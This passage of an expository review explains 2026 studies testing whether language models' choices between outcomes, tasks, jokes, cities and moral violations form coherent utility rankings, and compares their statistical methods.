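P(i over j) = Φ((uᵢ − uⱼ) / s)

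Here s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two noise terms, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If uᵢ exceeds uⱼ by s, the language model chooses i 84 percent of the time.

The formula gives the kayak the same utility whatever the alternative is. Without that restriction, it would fit any choices at all.

### Lives saved and policies

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven models and four lists of outcomes. One list contained 136 political policies. The other three each contained 150 to 168 outcomes in which some number of people or animals are saved, described by religion, country or species. The models answered each question with its two options in both orders, at temperature 0, the setting at which a model gives its most probable answer.

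Zhou and Ackerman set aside 5 percent of the pairs in each list and fitted utilities to choices from the rest. The fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4 percent of the choices in the set-aside pairs. The lowest figure was 88.9 percent, for DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3.5 9B on policies, and the highest was 100 percent, for MiMo V2.5 Pro on religions.

Some of these choices were probably easy to predict. Suppose a list of 168 outcomes combines each of six religions with each of 28 numbers of people. Only 420 of its 14,028 pairs have the same number of people in both outcomes. A tester who knew only that the model saves as many people as possible could predict 97 percent of its choices, even if the model had no consistent view about religions. But the policies didn't include numbers of people, and the average accuracy for them was still 92.1 percent.

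Merging outcomes that differ only in the number of people saved would reverse the favorable verdict. A model that saves 1,000 Buddhists rather than one Christian, and 1,000 Christians rather than one Buddhist, would then seem to contradict itself. Zhou and Ackerman have evidence against merging these outcomes, because the fitted utilities rose almost perfectly with the number saved. They also treat the order of the two options as irrelevant, and combined the answers from both orders to cancel any preference for the first or second option. A tester who judged each answer separately could find contradictions that disappear when the answers are combined.

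### Whether the preferences affect the model's work

Zhou and Ackerman then used the outcomes as incentives. They told each model that it was in a writing competition and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if it won. Each model wrote one text when the prize was an outcome from the top third of its ranking and another when the prize was from the bottom third. The texts were essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. Three other language models judged which text was better without seeing the incentives.

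More than half of the 8,400 pairs of texts ended in a tie. The text with the preferred incentive won 51.2 percent of the rest, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 48.7 to 53.6 percent. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. Letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference, nor did a larger gap in utility between the two outcomes.

The judges could detect better work, since texts won 76.8 percent of the time when Zhou and Ackerman urged the models to try hard. When the work would fund something harmful, the texts won only 40.5 percent of the time against texts written with no outcome at stake, even after Zhou and Ackerman removed refusals. This lower win rate makes it harder to explain the main result by saying the models ignored the sponsor or didn't believe in it.

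Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices between described outcomes don't show that a model is motivated to bring those outcomes about. The questionnaire and competition findings conflict only if "1,000 people saved" is the same outcome in both settings. If the model has preferences about which answer to give, it can rank the answers consistently without trying to save anyone. Zhou and Ackerman give no reason to rule out this description of the model's preferences, which is close to their own conclusion. Their result may not apply to the latest frontier models, which they didn't test.

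### Choices the model has to act on

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) object in *AI Revealed Preferences* that most studies of AI preferences record only what models say they would prefer. A model that chooses a kayak, for example, doesn't receive one. They make the same objection to an experiment in which models were told they were controlling a runaway trolley and their answers were described as revealed preferences, because the models were still answering a question about an imaginary trolley.

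In their own experiments, Wang and colleagues tested twenty models on 200 questions and 180 workplace tasks. The model names one of two tasks on the first line of its answer and then has to do it. Most of the questions came from Quora, but the researchers wrote 20 on subjects the models choose when they can write about anything. Nearly every model liked those 20 best. The workplace tasks came from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark, and the researchers cut off the answers after 300 tokens without warning the models.

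A third experiment shows why the kind of task should be part of the outcome. Each model chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. Many models chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, such as sorting words, than for creative ones, such as inventing metaphors. If outcomes were defined only by the amount of text, a model that preferred 200 tokens to 400 when sorting words but 400 to 200 when inventing metaphors would be incoherent. Wang and colleagues instead interpret the difference as an aversion to tedium.

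The study measured coherence by counting cycles among sets of three questions. Models with higher scores on an index of general capability produced fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67. This agrees with Mazeika and colleagues' finding, but in this study the models had to act on their choices.

The order in which the tasks were listed complicates the result. Wang and colleagues randomized which task came first, and several models strongly favored one position. For workplace tasks, being listed first multiplied the odds that Llama 3.3 70B would choose a task by 257. Because the order was random, a model that always chose the first task would form cycles in a quarter of all sets of three tasks, the same as a model that chose at random. But the preferences of the model that always chose the first task are perfectly coherent if the outcome is defined as "do the task listed first".

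Removing the models with the strongest position effects weakened the correlation for questions to −0.60, and the correlation between the models' ranks on the two measures was no longer statistically significant. For workplace tasks, the correlation among the remaining models was only −0.25. Some of the apparent growth in coherence may therefore occur because more capable models are less affected by position.

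Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all twenty models because they regard a cycle as incoherent whatever causes it. That is a reason to leave position out of the outcome, but they don't apply it when they measure how strongly a model prefers one task to another. For that measurement, they first subtract the effect of position. Either choice can make sense, depending on the purpose. Someone who controls the order of the options could exploit a model whose choices depend on position, while a tester who wants to know which tasks the model prefers should remove the effect.

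Making the model do the task answers the objection about imaginary outcomes, but it doesn't show how much the model would do to get the task it prefers. A tester could find out by adapting Zhou and Ackerman's competition, promising to ask the model one of its favorite questions if it writes a good essay, and then keeping that promise.

### Telling noise from incoherence

A cycle can also arise by chance. Suppose a model chooses A over B, B over C and A over C, each 55 percent of the time. Its ranking is consistent, though weak, but a tester who asks each question once will see a cycle about 25 percent of the time. To distinguish noise from incoherence, she has to ask each question repeatedly and estimate how often the model chooses each option.

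Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, did this with seven models whose weights are public. They used four lists of 50 items each:

- jokes, with the question of which is funnier
- people in the path of a self-driving car, with the question of whom to sacrifice
- American cities, with the question of which has more inhabitants
- radioactive isotopes, with the question of which has the longer half-life

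Each model compared every pair in a list several times, in both orders and with four wordings of the instructions.

Their test relies on a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If a model chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, then it must choose A over C at least as often as the larger of those two probabilities:

P(A over C) ≥ max(P(A over B), P(B over C))

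This follows if each item has one utility and the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every item. A's utility is then at least as high as B's, and B's is at least as high as C's. The utility gap between A and C is therefore at least as large as either of the other gaps, and a larger gap never makes the better item less likely to be chosen.

A model can violate the condition without forming a cycle. Suppose it chooses A over B 70 percent of the time, B over C 80 percent of the time, and A over C 60 percent of the time. Its most frequent choices fit the ranking A, B, C, but the condition requires the last probability to be at least 80 percent, so it falls short by 20 percentage points.

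Chawla and colleagues averaged these shortfalls over all sets of three items. Some shortfalls will appear by chance even if a model has a single ranking, so they built a null model to find out how large the average could be in that case. The null model describes statistically what the answers would look like if one noisy ranking produced them.

The null model assumes that the probability of choosing one item over another depends only on the gap between their average win rates, and that it never falls as the gap grows. The researchers fitted this relationship to each language model's answers, used it to simulate 1,000 new sets of answers, and calculated the average shortfall in each set. If the average shortfall in the language model's actual answers was larger than in almost all the simulations, they rejected the hypothesis that those answers followed a single ranking.

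They rejected it for nearly all 28 combinations of model and list. When they repeated the test separately for each wording and order, they found significant violations in all 28. In one example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

The violations varied greatly in size, and a statistically significant violation can be too small to matter for most purposes. For Qwen 3.6 35B on cities, the average shortfall was only 0.02 percentage points more than the null model predicted. For OLMo 3 7B on the self-driving car, it was about 9 points more.

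Chawla and colleagues say that no single ranking with noise can explain these results, but their test leaves two possibilities open. One is that some items' scores are noisier than others. Suppose a model has only a vague idea of Denver's size. Denver's score averages 1.5 with a standard deviation of 3, a second city always scores 1, and a third averages 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the noise is normally distributed, Denver beats the second city 57 percent of the time, the second beats the third 98 percent of the time, and Denver beats the third only 69 percent of the time. This violates strong stochastic transitivity, even though the average scores give a single ranking of the cities.

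The other possibility is that the labels affected the choices. Chawla and colleagues labeled the two items with random letters. According to their outline of the procedure, they drew the letters once for each pair and kept them for every wording and order. Buchanan and Foster's results for the labels A and B suggest that a model might favor some letters. If so, an item could have an advantage against one opponent and a disadvantage against another. Chawla and colleagues mention that the test could be repeated with the letters held fixed, but they didn't repeat it.

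Including the letter in the outcome might therefore remove some of the violations, and including the opponent would remove all of them. Chawla and colleagues randomized the letters because they regard any effect of the letter as a bias. They don't discuss splitting items by opponent. The factual lists clearly shouldn't be split this way, because Denver has the same population whichever city it is compared with. The case against splitting is weaker for jokes, because a joke may seem less funny next to a similar one.

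### Several rankings in one model

Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model switches between several consistent rankings. Suppose it uses each of the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B a third of the time. It then chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A two thirds of the time each, so its choices form a cycle on average. Voters split equally among these rankings would produce the same cycle in an election, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century.

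They fitted a statistical model with up to five rankings, each with its own weight and amount of noise. To check that the extra rankings weren't just fitting chance patterns in the data, they set aside some pairs and used the model to predict the answers. In most cases the mixture of rankings predicted these answers at least as well as a single ranking did. The improvement was largest for isotopes and the self-driving car, and small or absent for cities and jokes.

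The mixture doesn't account for all the violations. In eight of the 28 combinations, the fit put nearly all the weight on one ranking, even though the earlier test had rejected a single ranking for the same data. A mixture of rankings can't explain the violations in those eight, at least not in the form Chawla and colleagues fitted.

For some factual questions, the extra rankings may represent uncertainty. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two rankings, which together had 41 percent of the weight, but 41st in the ranking with the most weight. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States. A model that isn't sure how big Denver is could produce this pattern without having several sets of preferences.

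If a tester includes the active ranking in the outcome, the language model becomes coherent again, as does an agent whose values vary by context. But the tester can't tell from the prompt which ranking is active, because the fitted model picks one at random for each answer. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge having no independent evidence for the separate rankings, and suggest looking for it in the models' written reasoning or internal activity.

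### Moral principles and the order of the question

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two situations was morally worse. Each situation violated one of seven principles, including fairness, loyalty and care for others' physical well-being. In one, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats, and in another, an ambassador jokes abroad about the stupidity of Americans. The situations came in six sets of seven, from more to less severe. Each set had 21 pairs, and Wasson and colleagues analyzed the two orders of each pair separately, giving 12 groups of answers for each model.

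They didn't sample repeated answers. The model had to reply "1" or "2", and they read the probability of each directly before the model produced any text. They then checked three conditions:

| Condition | What it requires | Groups that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak utility model | One ranking matches every pair at least 50 percent of the time | 36 of 60 |
| High certainty model | One ranking matches every pair at least 90 percent of the time | 8 of 60 |
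| General random utility model | Some mixture of rankings gives exactly the observed probabilities | 13 of 60 |

The result of 36 out of 60 is far better than chance, since random answers to 21 questions would fit a ranking only 0.24 percent of the time, though Wasson and colleagues emphasize the failures. GPT-5.2 did best, meeting the first condition in 10 of its 12 groups and the second in 6.

The mixture that Chawla and colleagues propose is a special case of the general random utility model, so it couldn't exactly reproduce the probabilities in the 47 groups that failed the third condition. But exact agreement is a very demanding standard. If a language model always chooses A over B and B over C, every ranking in the mixture must put A above C, so the model fails if it chooses A over C only 97 percent of the time. The paper leaves a blank where it should give the tolerance for small discrepancies,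 so it's unclear how close a group had to come to pass.

Reversing the order of the situations changed the ranking, or the violations, in 26 of 30 cases. In one of Grok's sets, physical care fell from first place to sixth. Wasson and colleagues argue for leaving order out of the outcome because someone judging two wrongs shouldn't reach a different conclusion depending on which came first. They don't object to a ranking that changes between sets of situations, since the details of a situation may justify the change.

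When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over both orders and all six sets, four of the five models met the first and third conditions. All four ranked violations of physical care as the worst and violations of loyalty as the least bad. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok, the average ranking didn't match the ranking from any single group. The researchers call this an aggregation artifact.

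Averaging over the order of the options can make incoherent choices look coherent. Suppose a model always chooses the situation listed first. If the tester lists the pairs as A-B, B-C and C-A, the choices form a cycle, and if she reverses each pair, they form the opposite cycle. Averaged over both orders, the model chooses each situation in a pair half the time, which is consistent with indifference between all three.

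Zhou and Ackerman also averaged over the two orders to remove the effect of position. This helps find out what a model would prefer without that effect, but it can't show that the model's actual answers are consistent. Averaging over the six sets also assumes that killing stray cats and hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler are the same outcome, "a violation of physical care". A model could rank the situations within every set consistently and still have no general ranking of the principles.

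### How one ranking can predict 94 percent of choices and still be rejected

Zhou and Ackerman found that a single ranking predicted about 94 percent of choices, while Chawla and colleagues rejected a single ranking for almost every model and list. The two studies tested different models, but the results could both be true of the same one. Their methods differ in several ways:

| Study | Outcomes | Order and wording | Answers recorded | What the test checks |
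|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Ackerman | Described policies and lives saved | Combines both orders | The most probable answer in each order | How many new choices the fitted utilities predict |
| Wang and colleagues | Questions and tasks the model must do | Randomizes order | One choice for each pair | How many sets of three form a cycle |
| Chawla and colleagues | Jokes, people, cities and isotopes | Combines two orders and four wordings, then tests each separately | Repeated answers | Whether the violations exceed what one noisy ranking would produce |
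| Wasson and colleagues | Seven moral violations in each set | Tests each order separately | Exact probabilities | Whether all 21 probabilities fit one ranking or a mixture |

The most important difference is between predicting an answer and predicting its probability. Suppose a model ranks three jokes A-B-C 60 percent of the time and B-C-A the other 40 percent. It would choose A over B 60 percent of the time, B over C every time, and A over C 60 percent of the time. At temperature 0 it would give the more probable answer to each question, so the ranking A-B-C would predict all its choices. But strong stochastic transitivity requires it to choose A over C every time, so Chawla and colleagues' test would reject a single ranking, given enough answers.

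The tests also treat errors differently. An accuracy of 94 percent doesn't show whether the errors in the other 6 percent of choices are random. Chawla and colleagues' test checks for patterns among the errors that equal, independent noise wouldn't produce. With enough repeated answers, it can detect a pattern that hardly affects accuracy, such as the tiny violation for Qwen 3.6 on cities.

A test that requires every answer to fit is stricter still. Suppose a ranking of seven situations correctly predicts each of the 21 choices with probability 0.944, independently of the others. The chance that it predicts all 21 is about 30 percent, and the chance that the answers fit any ranking at all is about 43 percent. A model with the average accuracy that Zhou and Ackerman found could therefore fail the weak utility model more often than not.

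The choice of outcomes also matters, because the same model could do well on one list and badly on another. Saving 1,000 people rather than one is an easy choice, while many pairs of jokes are about equally funny. On a list with more close calls, noise, position and labels can change more of the answers.

Zhou and Ackerman tested DeepSeek V3.2, as did Wasson and colleagues. In the first study, a single ranking predicted 93.4 percent of its choices on average. In the second, its choices fit a ranking in 9 of 12 groups, but never with at least 90 percent certainty on every pair. These results are compatible because, at temperature 0, a model that favors an option by 55 to 45 gives the same answer as a model that is certain of it.

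A direct comparison would apply both kinds of test to the same outcomes. A tester could ask DeepSeek V3.2 about Zhou and Ackerman's 136 policies many times at temperature 1, in both orders, with new labels each time. She could then calculate how often a single ranking predicts the more frequent answer, and check whether the remaining errors look like noise. If they don't, violations concentrated in a few policies on which the model's answers vary a lot would suggest uneven noise, while groups of policies moving up and down together would suggest that the model is switching between rankings.
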